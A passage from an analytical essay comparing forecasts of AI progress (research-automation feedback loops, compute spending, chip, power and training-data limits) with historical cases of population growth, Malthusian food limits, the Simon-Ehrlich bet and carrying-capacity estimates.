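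Both statements could be true if ideas are getting harder to find, because a lab would then need more and more research labour just to keep progress steady, and AI could be supplying it. Otherwise, the October finding deserves more weight, because it rests on a measured index, while the later remark came from an executive describing the company's products.

### From capability to research labour

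Tom Davidson, who has modelled these feedback loops for several years, splits the loop into three links: capability produces research labour, labour produces total research effort, and effort produces more capability. He says in *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) that the link from capability to labour now looks much stronger than it did before METR's assessment, because a moderate rise in the capability index came with a large rise in useful labour.

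Doubling the pace of progress takes much more than twice the labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more, given that capability depends on both better methods and more training compute. If compute growth provided a third to a half of past progress and continues at the same rate, methods must improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

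Researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, the increase in labour has to be the square of the increase in speed, so making progress 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises the estimate to about 10 times because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner.

Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12-fold, but this is weak support. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report in May and found that the report's staff survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Output counts are also weak support. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

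Research judgement is the most likely weak point in this link. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that models usually match or beat skilled people on coding and optimisation tasks. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, and in *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that the models could "not yet" automate the organisation.

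This pattern may exist because reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer, but it can take months or years to find out whether a research direction was good.

A small amount of work that AI cannot speed up can limit how much faster research gets overall. Suppose judgement takes a tenth of a researcher's time. Even if AI did everything else instantly, the researcher would get only ten times as much done. Cotra's estimate is already that high, so either judgement takes less time, or AI helps with it more than the tests suggest, or the estimate is too high. Researchers could make up for weak judgement by having AI try many more ideas, but every trial uses compute.

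The AI loop could fail here much as the population loop did. AI could keep improving on tasks with checkable answers without learning to choose good research directions. The measurements at Anthropic would not yet show such a failure, because people still choose the directions. METR found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training.

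Anthropic researchers described "signs of life" to METR, and Kinniment and colleagues found progress on tasks that are hard to score. Mowshowitz quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and research is plausibly close to full automation by the end of that year. The later date holds only if the remaining work is no harder to automate than the work AI has already taken over.

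### From labour to research effort

A shortage of compute for experiments could make extra labour almost useless. Economists disagree about how well labour and compute can substitute for each other. If both matter equally and substitute fairly well, as in Cotra's calculation, ten times the labour produces 3.2 times the research effort. If they substitute very poorly, the scarcer input limits progress, and more labour achieves very little until compute grows faster too.

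Davidson argues that METR's findings rule out the strong view, because progress roughly doubled without faster growth in compute. The argument assumes that AI labour caused most of the speed-up, which the public cannot check. If better methods happened to become easier to find, progress could have doubled even with a severe bottleneck.

A bottleneck could also appear later, and Davidson regards this as the most plausible version. Suppose that research effort is the harmonic mean of labour and experiment compute, each starting at 1. If compute stays fixed, ten times the labour raises effort to 1.8, but even unlimited labour raises it only to 2. Research would speed up considerably at first and then hardly any further.

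A related worry is that some improved algorithms may work only at larger scales, so researchers could not find or use them until training compute had grown. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Davidson counts this as evidence against the worry, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the finding.

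This kind of bottleneck also makes it harder for growth to accelerate in the standard model. If labour and experiments matter equally and compute stays fixed, λ is effectively halved, from 0.75 to 0.375 in the earlier example. Growth would then accelerate only if β were below 0.375.

### From effort to capability

Ideas may get harder to find, which can slow progress even when research effort is plentiful. In the table's slow case, where λ is 0.75 and β is 1.25, keeping the growth rate constant takes about 3.2 times as much labour after each doubling of efficiency. AI supplies only twice as much, so progress slows. In the fast case, where β is 0.25, it takes only 1.26 times as much, and the extra labour speeds up the next doubling.

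Recent experience counts slightly against the pessimistic case. Davidson attributes part of the faster progress to AI research having become easier, citing reinforcement learning, and so thinks this link is a little stronger than it had seemed. A new method can give researchers a new supply of ideas, as reinforcement learning did, but one case doesn't show how often that will happen.

Training time limits the loop differently. If each new model needs months of training, better researchers cannot shorten the generation time below that. AI might make training faster, and Ord discusses a 2025 proposal by Daniel Eth and Davidson in which each generation of models trains a little faster than the one before. Eth and Davidson don't expect such gains to continue forever. Improvements to an existing model or the software around it avoid the delay, but they are likely to run out sooner if nobody trains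 a new model.

A minimum training time would limit the growth rate, but the feedback loop would still operate. Davidson thinks automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even if it never accelerated after that, and that whether it would keep accelerating "could go either way".

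## Temporary boosts: falling death rates and rising spending on compute

A growth rate can rise without any feedback loop when one of the quantities behind it moves to a new level. The boost ends when the move is complete. Falling death rates gave world population growth such a boost in the twentieth century. The compute used to train AI models has been getting several of these boosts at once, mostly from rising spending.

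### The arithmetic of a falling death rate

Suppose a country has 40 births and 30 deaths a year for every 1,000 people, so its population grows by 1 percent a year. Better health care then cuts deaths to 10 while births stay at 40, and growth rises to 3 percent. Later, births fall to 20 and growth returns to 1 percent. The table assumes that deaths fall steadily over 40 years and births fall steadily over the next 40.

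| Year | Births per 1,000 | Deaths per 1,000 | Growth rate | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 1% | 100 |
| 20 | 40 | 20 | 2% | 135 |
| 40 | 40 | 10 | 3% | 223 |
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 2% | 367 |
| 80 | 20 | 10 | 1% | 495 |

In year 80 the growth rate is back to 1 percent, but the temporary boost has left the population permanently 2.2 times as large as it would have been at a constant 1 percent.

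A forecaster in year 40 would have seen growth speed up every year for four decades. Extending that acceleration gives a growth rate of 4 percent in year 60, which requires that nobody die, and 5 percent in year 80, which is more than the birth rate. The forecaster could have ruled this out without knowing anything about future births.

Assuming that growth stays at its 3 percent peak is a less obvious mistake. It gives a population of 739 in year 80, about 50 percent above the true figure, and the country does not reach 739 until year 120. Growth of 3 percent is possible as long as births stay at 40, so nothing in year 40 proves the forecast wrong. But by then, even eliminating all deaths would add only one percentage point to growth, while a fall in births could subtract three or more. The peak rate was a poor central forecast even before births changed, because nearly every large change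 that was still possible would lower it.

### Why the world's growth rate peaked in the 1960s

The first lasting fall in death rates began in north-western Europe in the late eighteenth century, as food supplies became more reliable and, later, cities built sewers and clean water systems. In most of Asia, Africa and Latin America, death rates fell much later and much faster, because vaccines, antibiotics and insecticides against malarial mosquitoes arrived there within a few years of one another, around the end of the Second World War. In Ceylon, now Sri Lanka, deaths fell from about 20 per thousand people in 1946 to about 14 in 1947 during a DDT spraying campaign, though researchers dispute how much of the drop the spraying caused.

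The United Nations estimates that the world had roughly 37 births and 20 deaths per thousand people in 1950, and roughly 34 births and 13 deaths in the late 1960s. Growth rose from about 1.7 to about 2.1 percent a year because the death rate fell more than the birth rate. Golosovsky dates the peak in growth to 1962, but in other data series it comes a few years later. The exact year is hard to determine because births in China dropped during the famine of 1959 to 1961 and then rebounded.

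In Golosovsky's plot of growth rate against population size, the growth rate rises in nearly a straight line up to about 3 billion people and then falls sharply. There was no sign of the turn in the rising part of the graph. Someone who projected growth of 2.1 percent a year from the 1968 population of 3.5 billion would have expected nearly 11 billion people by 2022, about 36 percent more than the actual 8 billion.

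Part of the boost has yet to fade. The world has about 16 births per thousand people a year and grows by a little over 0.8 percent, which leaves about 8 deaths per thousand. But life expectancy is about 73 years, and a population of constant size with that life expectancy loses one person in 73 each year, or about 14 per thousand. Today's death rate is lower only because the population is still young. As it ages, the death rate will rise even if health does not get worse, and at 14 per thousand, deaths would cancel most of the present growth without a further fall in the birth rate.

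### What the growth in training compute consists of

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. Compute equals the money spent multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. The cost of training has risen 3.5-fold a year, and since 2023 the performance of AI chips per dollar has risen 49 percent a year. Multiplied together, these give 5.2-fold annual growth, close to the measured figure. On a logarithmic scale, where multiplying becomes adding, spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

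Better chips can keep raising performance per dollar without taking a larger share of any resource, although the gains come in spurts. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over. Rising spending is more like a falling death rate, because it boosts growth only while it moves from one level to another. Some of the increase has paid for longer training runs and some for a larger share of the world's AI chips. The rest depends on the share of world income spent on AI.

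Training runs have been getting about 1.4 times as long each year, according to Epoch AI. A run that lasts 40 percent longer on the same chips costs about 40 percent more, so this is part of the growth in cost, not an addition to it. It cannot continue for long. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An earlier start gives a longer run but commits the developer to older chips and older methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L does an amount of useful work proportional to

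L · exp(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve by 35 percent a year and methods threefold. That makes g about 1.4 a year, and the best length is 8.6 months. On current trends the longest runs reach it around May 2027, although the 90 percent interval stretches from August 2025 to September 2029. If methods improved sixfold a year, the limit would be under six months.

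Once training runs stop getting longer, training compute grows about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, and its doubling time lengthens from 5.2 months to 6.5. Developers could avoid the slowdown by adding chips faster, but then they would reach the other limits sooner.

### Shares of the world's chips and of its income

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute together used less than half. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's only until the company holds nearly all of it. If two companies hold a fifth of the world's compute and their combined share grows by a third each year, that share doubles in about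 two and a half years and reaches about 80 percent after five, leaving little room to grow faster than the world's supply.

Growth in the supply of AI computing power has already slowed. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year while supply grew 2.5-fold, those runs' share of the supply would double every year.

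World income sets a firmer limit on this growth. In May 2026 Epoch AI expected capital spending on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during the year, almost 1 percent of world output. If that share doubled every year, spending would reach about 16 percent of world output after four years and exceed all of it after seven. Spending would run into trouble well before then, because all the world's investment, including houses, roads and factories, is only about a quarter of output.

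The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 percent a year. If that continued while the economy grew by 5 percent a year in nominal terms, spending that started at 1 percent of the economy would reach 18 percent after six years and pass 100 percent in the tenth. This slower pace postpones the limit by only a few years.

A much faster-growing economy would raise the limit. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer gain share, capital spending would have to more than double every year to sustain fourfold growth in their compute. It considers this feasible only if AI starts to speed up economic growth dramatically. The feedback loop through AI research might cause that speedup, but investors would have to keep paying until it did.

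So far they are paying. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the largest cloud companies' expected AI spending for 2026 at nearly $700 billion. Mantell and Stewart reported in June that capital spending had reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter, up from $140.6 billion the quarter before, and put the figure for 2027 at over $1 trillion. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies as a group would have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep increasing it.

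Financing does not seem to be the immediate obstacle, at least for Anthropic, which Epoch AI examined as a case study in August. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling each year.

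### Chips and electricity

The supply of chips also limits how much compute money can buy. Mantell and Stewart cite an estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can process for users is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. Paying customers therefore compete with training runs for the same hardware, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Supply can still jump. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which helps to make Google's TPU chips, doubled the computing power it shipped from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to the equivalent of 2 million Nvidia H100 chips. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold the equivalent of only about 20 million H100s in total.

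If a single company's electricity use keeps growing exponentially, it could soon approach a whole country's. OpenAI's data centres had a capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Its internal forecast for 2027 is in the "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 12 gigawatts, growth slows from about threefold a year to 2.5-fold. Four more years of 2.5-fold growth would bring OpenAI to 470 gigawatts, close to the roughly 500 that the United States uses on average.

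A one-gigawatt data centre draws about as much power as a million American homes. Epoch AI finds that one costs about $38 billion up front and takes about two years to build, so many of the sites that will matter in 2028 are already visible. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. The current record holder, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s. Meta's Hyperion should have the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. Unless a larger site opens first, that would lengthen the doubling time to about 11 months.

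Compute would keep growing even if spending stopped growing, because companies would keep adding better chips to the ones they already had. If yearly additions of compute had been growing 2.5-fold a year and spending then leveled off, additions would grow only by the 49 percent a year that comes from better chips. If no chips wore out, the total stock would still grow by 89 percent in the first year, 70 percent in the second and 62 percent in the third. The slowdown would show up in new orders long before it was obvious in the total, much as the world's population kept growing quickly for decades after its growth rate peaked.

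### Reinforcement learning as a second boost

Pretraining and reinforcement learning share a developer's training compute. When developers began to train reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, reinforcement learning used only a small part of that compute, so they could increase it very quickly without adding much to the total. If reinforcement learning starts at 1 percent of training compute and grows twentyfold a year while the total grows fivefold, its share rises to 4 percent after one year, 16 percent after two and 64 percent after three. A fourth year at the same pace would require more than the total, so its growth has to slow to about the total's fivefold rate.

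*METR Time Horizons*, an essay that an outside commentator posted in early 2026, used this kind of reasoning to forecast a slowdown. METR had originally found that time horizons doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold growth a year. Among models from 2024 and 2025, the doubling time was about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year. The essay suggested that rapid growth in reinforcement learning explained the difference. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable fraction of compute spending, and that time horizons would go back to doubling every seven months. The gains would remain, as they did when death rates fell. Two years at the faster pace would leave time horizons about ten times as long as they would otherwise have been.

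Epoch AI found that the best score on its capability index began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when leading developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. The timing is weak evidence that these methods caused the faster rise. Stronger evidence comes from *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which Anthropic's chief science officer released the company's record of pretraining loss. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's version of the index, so better pretraining cannot explain much of that rise.

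By November 2026 the predicted slowdown had not appeared. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year. This is strong evidence against a slowdown that began early in the year, but only weak evidence against a recent one. A return to seven-month doublings in January 2026 would have raised the average doubling time across two years of models to about 4.5 months. A return in late May would have raised it only to 4.0, which such noisy estimates can't reliably distinguish from 3.6. The essay's forecast also has until the end of 2027 to come true.

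Another source of growth may have made up for slowing gains from reinforcement learning. METR's guess that AI now accounts for most of Anthropic's speed-up would fit this, because the feedback loop of AI speeding up AI research would have become the main source of growth. Pretraining could also have made up the difference. Radar Digital reports a METR estimate that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, without a matching acceleration in capability. Researchers have not agreed on what this means, but slower gains from reinforcement learning could partly explain it.

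In November 2026, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that the boost reached different companies at different times. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024 and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025, but neither company has sped up twice. On this view, Anthropic went through the same acceleration that OpenAI had earlier, and AI help with research is not needed to explain it.

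If that is right, extrapolating the leading score is misleading. The score belongs to whichever company is ahead, so two temporary boosts, one after the other, can look like a single long period of fast progress. Falling death rates had a similar effect, since they fell in Asia and Africa after population growth had already slowed in much of Europe.

METR's public evidence does not rule this out, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning without increasing the total. The redacted evidence may settle the matter. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists the allocation of compute as one of three measures that the company has started to share. Regular figures for reinforcement learning's share of compute would show when that share stopped rising.

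### How much a compute slowdown would matter

All these limits apply to compute, and capability need not slow by the same amount. Kaplan writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ operations in training. Kaplan adds that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capability, and that outside estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) passes on a clarification from Anthropic that the operation count includes reinforcement learning.

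That number is surprisingly low compared with the trend. Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. If compute grew fivefold each year from there, a leading model would use 10²⁶ operations in March 2024 and 2.5 × 10²⁷ in March 2026. Most of the year's Claude models therefore used less compute than a leading model on that trend would have used two years earlier.

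"Most" allows exceptions, though. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more than 10²⁶, and the fivefold trend describes only the largest models. But Epoch AI has little data on closed models released since early 2025. If outsiders have also overestimated other companies' training runs, growth in training compute may already have slowed without outsiders noticing.

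People who study these trends disagree about how much of AI progress comes from compute. Epoch AI's dashboard describes AI progress as "dominated by scale", while *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 percent of it to better algorithms. The table shows how fast overall progress would be, compared with today, if compute growth slowed and algorithms kept improving at the present rate. It attributes all non-algorithmic progress to compute, and the last column represents the view that scale dominates.

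| Growth of training compute | Algorithms 80% of progress | Algorithms 60% | Algorithms 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5× a year (recent trend) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5× a year (growth in chip sales) | 91% | 83% | 70% |
| 1.49× a year (better chips only) | 85% | 70% | 47% |

If algorithms contribute 60 percent or more, even a complete stop in spending growth would slow progress by less than a third. Kaplan's account of Anthropic deserves some weight because it draws on the company's own records, while outsiders have had to guess. But it describes only one company, and other developers may have relied more on scale.

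The table assumes that algorithms would keep improving at the same rate, which is probably too optimistic. Experiments also use compute, which Kaplan calls "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Limiting only the size of training runs might do little harm, since it could free chips for experiments, but a slowdown in the total supply of compute would reduce both training runs and experiments.

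Some of the algorithmic progress may also be temporary. If much of the recent algorithmic gains came from raising reinforcement learning's share of training from almost nothing to a large fraction, algorithms will contribute less once that share levels off, unless researchers find another method with as much room to grow.

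## Resource limits that moved: food and training data

Chips, electricity and money limit how quickly AI developers can add compute. Developers could also run out of text to train on, because people have written a finite amount of it and training datasets keep growing. Forecasters can estimate when a supply will run out by comparing its slow growth with the faster growth in demand. Malthus made the best-known calculation of this kind, for food.

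### Malthus's two ratios

Malthus, in *An Essay on the Principle of Population*, started from the United States, where land was plentiful, people married young and the population had doubled in 25 years. He took this as the rate at which an unchecked population grows. For food, he considered Britain, where he thought the best possible policy might double the harvest in 25 years, but a second doubling in the next 25 would be "contrary to all our knowledge of the qualities of land". He therefore assumed food production would grow by the same absolute amount every 25 years, and thought even that far too generous.

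| Years from start | Unchecked population (millions) | People the food could support (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 25 | 14 | 14 |
| 50 | 28 | 21 |
| 75 | 56 | 28 |
| 100 | 112 | 35 |

Malthus argued that something must stop Britain's population from reaching 112 million. Fear of poverty might lead people to marry later, or hunger and disease might kill them. He said these checks always brought misery or vice.

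A food surplus would only postpone the shortage. Under Malthus's assumptions, food growth slows from 4 percent a year at the start to 0.8 percent after a century, while unchecked population keeps growing at 2.8 percent. Even if Britain had started with ten times the food it needed, the surplus would have lasted only about 154 years.

Malthus also described how people respond to scarcity. When population grows faster than the food supply, wages fall and food prices rise, so fewer people marry. Cheap labour then encourages farmers to hire more workers and plough new land until the food supply catches up. More people can then afford to marry, and the cycle repeats. In this account, scarcity leads to more farming but not to better methods, so nobody ends up richer.

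This describes some earlier societies fairly well. Wages in Europe tended to fall as population grew and to rise after the Black Death killed much of it. But *Fireside Friday, September 19, 2025 (On the Use and Abuse of Malthus)* (2025), an essay by a historian of Rome, points out that farming populations usually grew so slowly that new techniques, trade or plagues arrived before they reached the ceiling. Malthus wrote just as Britain's death rate began to fall, and he treated an unusual burst of growth as normal.

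Malthus also applied the two ratios to the whole world, which he assumed had a billion people. Over the 225 years to 2023, those ratios imply that population would grow 512-fold if unchecked and food production tenfold. Population actually grew about eightfold, and people ate better on average in 2023 than in 1798, so food production must have approached or passed the tenfold increase that he considered wildly optimistic. He was also wrong that population always increases when there is food for it, which stopped being true once well-fed people chose smaller families.

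### The famines Ehrlich expected

Ehrlich opened *The Population Bomb* (1968) by declaring that the battle to feed humanity was over. He expected hundreds of millions of people to starve in the 1970s despite any emergency programmes governments began. Famines struck Bangladesh, Cambodia, Ethiopia and other countries in that decade, but estimates of the deaths total a few million, perhaps a fiftieth of the 200 million that his forecast implied at minimum. War and government policy caused many of those deaths.

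According to the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, the world's food supply rose from about 2,200 calories per person per day in 1961 to about 2,900 around 2020, while the population grew 2.5-fold. Cereal harvests grew about 3.4-fold. Farmers harvested only about 14 percent more land, but the average yield tripled, from roughly 1.35 to 4.1 tonnes per hectare.

Much of the increase in poorer countries came from the Green Revolution, a set of changes to farming that worked only in combination. Nitrogen fertiliser makes wheat produce heavier heads of grain, but the tall stems of traditional varieties fall over under the weight. The American plant breeder Norman Borlaug, who joined a Rockefeller Foundation programme in Mexico in 1944, crossed local wheat with short-stemmed wheat descended from a Japanese variety. The new plants put more of their growth into grain, and because they stayed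 upright, farmers could use much more fertiliser.

Borlaug also grew two generations a year at sites far apart. This halved the breeding time and favoured plants that could grow at many latitudes, including in India and Pakistan. The extra fertiliser was worth using only if the plants had enough water, so farmers dug wells. Early-ripening varieties let many farmers grow a second crop each year, and guaranteed prices made the investment less risky. India imported 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed in 1966. Its wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

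Ehrlich's book therefore came out when the new seeds were already spreading. Borlaug had started work on them 24 years earlier with a foundation's money, and governments paid for much of what followed, so the seeds weren't a quick response to high prices. If nobody had begun until 1968, they might have arrived too late for the 1970s.

Along with the forecast, Ehrlich proposed harsh policies. Demsas (2026), in *Paul Ehrlich was wrong about everything*, writes that Ehrlich wanted to pressure India into sterilising men who already had several children, with the help of American helicopters and surgical instruments.

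In 1898 the chemist William Crookes warned of a wheat shortage. Farmers depended on nitrates from Chile for fertiliser, and he expected demand to exhaust the deposits within decades. But he also said that chemists could prevent the shortage by making fertiliser from the nitrogen in air. Fritz Haber demonstrated a practical method in 1909, and a German factory was using it by 1913.

That method now relies mostly on natural gas, another finite stock. *Watching Population Bomb*, an essay on world population, argues that fossil fuels support most of the people alive today and that numbers will fall as the fuels run out. Manufacturers can also make the fertiliser with hydrogen from water and renewable electricity, though this usually costs more. Running out of gas would therefore make food more expensive but not by itself end the supply of fertiliser.

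### The bet on five metals

The economist Julian Simon thought scarcity prompted people to find more of a resource, use less of it or replace it, so its price would not rise in the long run. In 1980 he let Ehrlich choose the resources for a bet. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) gives the terms. Ehrlich picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, with $200 on each. Simon would pay the difference if their total inflation-adjusted price was higher after ten years, and Ehrlich would pay it if the total was lower.

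All five metals became cheaper in real terms, although the world's population grew by about 900 million, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07. Cato Unbound's *Resources Are More Abundant Than Ever, and People Are the Reason* (2021) puts the real fall in price at 36 percent, though some accounts take the cheque to mean a fall of 58 percent. The cheque fits the 36 percent figure if it was in 1990 dollars. Inflation was 58 percent, so metals that cost $1,000 in 1980 would have cost $1,580 in 1990 if their prices had kept pace. They cost $1,003.93, and the difference of $576.07 is 36 percent of $1,580.

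Simon was lucky with the dates. *Luck or skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) found that Ehrlich would have won most ten-year bets on the same metals since 1900. HumanProgress' *Luck or insight*, which defends Simon, puts that paper's figure at 61 percent. Our World in Data scored each metal separately by calendar decade and found a roughly even split. Kirchner's *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years* reports that Simon would also have won in the 1980s and 1990s with a basket of 42 commodities, but that China's industrialisation pushed prices up after 2000.

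The longer price record supports Simon more strongly than the bet does. Real prices of the five metals are about the same as in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper a year and 250 times as much nickel. Meadows objects that prices show almost nothing about physical scarcity until a resource is nearly gone. A flat price doesn't show how much copper is left, but if miners had been running out of good ore without finding better methods, each ton should have become far more expensive to produce as output grew.

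Ehrlich later proposed a second bet, mostly on environmental conditions, but Simon preferred measures of human welfare. *Truth Serum*, which examines the proposal, reports that food per person and life expectancy rose between 1994 and 2004, the period the bet would have covered. Simon's argument works best for things people buy and sell. Nobody owns the atmosphere, so damage to it can grow without raising a price that would encourage people to find a substitute.

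### Has the world passed its carrying capacity?

Ehrlich, who died in March 2026, co-wrote a last paper on these limits. In *Earth has surpassed its sustainable human carrying capacity*, Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026) plotted the world's growth rate against its population, as Golosovsky had. Extending the nearly straight decline since 1962 to zero growth gives a maximum of 11.7 to 12.4 billion people, between 2067 and 2076. The researchers put the sustainable population much lower, at about 2.5 billion, and argue that the world has exceeded it by using up fossil fuels and other stocks.

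They support the lower figure in two ways. The first uses the population at which growth was fastest before 1950, which they put at 2.47 billion. They date that peak to 1929–30, when the world had only a little over 2 billion people, so the figure seems to come from a line fitted to those earlier years rather than from the actual population at the time. The second uses the ecological footprint, which converts human demands on nature into an area of land and sea. By this measure humanity now uses 1.7 Earths. Their target of 0.5 Earths gives 2.35 billion people at present consumption. A target of 0.7 would give 3.3 billion, and a target of one Earth 4.7 billion, so the close match between the two methods depends on the target they chose.

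The ecologist Phillip Haubrock published a comment with seven criticisms, including that falling birth rates during the demographic transition can explain the slowdown without any ecological limit. Bradshaw, Judge and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to comment on ‘Global human population has surpassed Earth’s sustainable carrying capacity’*, answer that the transition describes what happened without explaining it. They point to the Indian state of Kerala, where fertility fell below replacement at modest incomes, and to Saudi Arabia, where it stayed high despite wealth. They add that environmental pressure can act through people's choices about having children, without famine.

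Their examples show that income alone doesn't determine fertility, but not that a resource limit does. Their explanation for Kerala's decline is education, health services and the position of women. Their data also show life expectancy rising throughout the slowdown, which a shortage of food or water would not normally produce.

The footprint has critics too. Breakthrough Institute's *Correction, Coercion, or Collapse* describes how the footprint combines carbon emissions with land for crops, grazing, forests and buildings. Blomqvist and colleagues showed in *PLOS Biology* in 2013 that nearly all the excess comes from carbon, which the measure converts into the area of forest needed to absorb it. Cleaner energy would therefore raise the "sustainable" population considerably. Emissions do real damage, but the measure does not establish a fixed number of people the Earth can support.

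Bradshaw and colleagues cite a review of 94 earlier estimates of the limit to world population. The estimates ranged from 650 million people with little technology to 288 billion with the best imaginable, and they depended far more on the assumed technology than on the planet itself.

### Why fixed-stock calculations fail

If a stock S stays the same size while demand D grows by a factor g each year, demand reaches the stock after

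T = ln(S/D) / ln(g)

years. When demand grows quickly, even a large mistake about the stock moves the date only a little. If demand grows 2.4-fold a year, for example, a tenfold larger stock postpones the date by just 2.6 years. The date is useful as a warning, but it is a forecast of trouble only if nothing can replace the resource.

Scarcity makes replacements more profitable, but they may still arrive too late or be too expensive for the people who need them. Starting in 1845, potato blight destroyed the main food of Ireland's poor within a few seasons. Other food existed, but many families could not afford it, relief was inadequate, and about a million people died.

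Unlike food, text can be reused. A developer who has trained a model on every useful page can train the next one on the same pages, so running out of new text stops datasets from growing but does not shrink them.

### The stock of human text

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI (2022) expected AI developers to use up all high-quality text by 2024. Their 2024 revision moved the central estimate for public human text to 2028, with an 80 percent interval from 2026 to 2032.

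The calculation starts with about 250 billion web pages in Google's index. At 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token, these contain roughly 440 trillion tokens. Allowing for uncertainty in each number raises the central estimate to 510 trillion. The calculation then assumes that only 10 to 40 percent of this text is good enough for training and that developers can use the good part several times. This gives an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90 percent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

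The 2022 estimate was about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. The estimate later rose thirtyfold, to 300 trillion, although people had not written much more text. Other researchers had found that carefully filtered web pages could be as useful as books and scientific papers, and that models could learn from the same text more than once. The largest training datasets had around 10 trillion tokens, and datasets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. At that pace, a dataset takes 3.9 years to grow thirtyfold, which accounts for the four-year change in the forecast.

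Developers who release model weights often publish dataset sizes. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025, a 2.4-fold increase that matches the earlier trend. Qwen3's dataset is about an eighth of the estimated stock of 300 trillion tokens. If datasets kept growing at that rate from April 2025, one would reach the size of the full stock in late 2027.

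The leading American companies do not publish such figures, but their compute gives a clue. Villalobos and colleagues calculate the dataset that makes the best use of C operations of training compute as

D = √(20C/6)

The formula assumes 20 tokens for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For 10²⁶ operations, more than most of Anthropic's 2026 models used, it gives about 18 trillion tokens. Developers often train a smaller model on more text because it is cheaper to run. For the same number of operations, five times as many tokens per parameter would take 41 trillion tokens, and a hundred times as many would take 183 trillion, still below the stock.

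Slower growth in training compute would postpone the limit. The best dataset size grows with the square root of compute, so fivefold annual growth in compute implies 2.2-fold annual growth in data. If compute grew only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales do, datasets would grow 1.6-fold a year, and a dataset the size of Qwen3's would reach 300 trillion tokens in late 2029.

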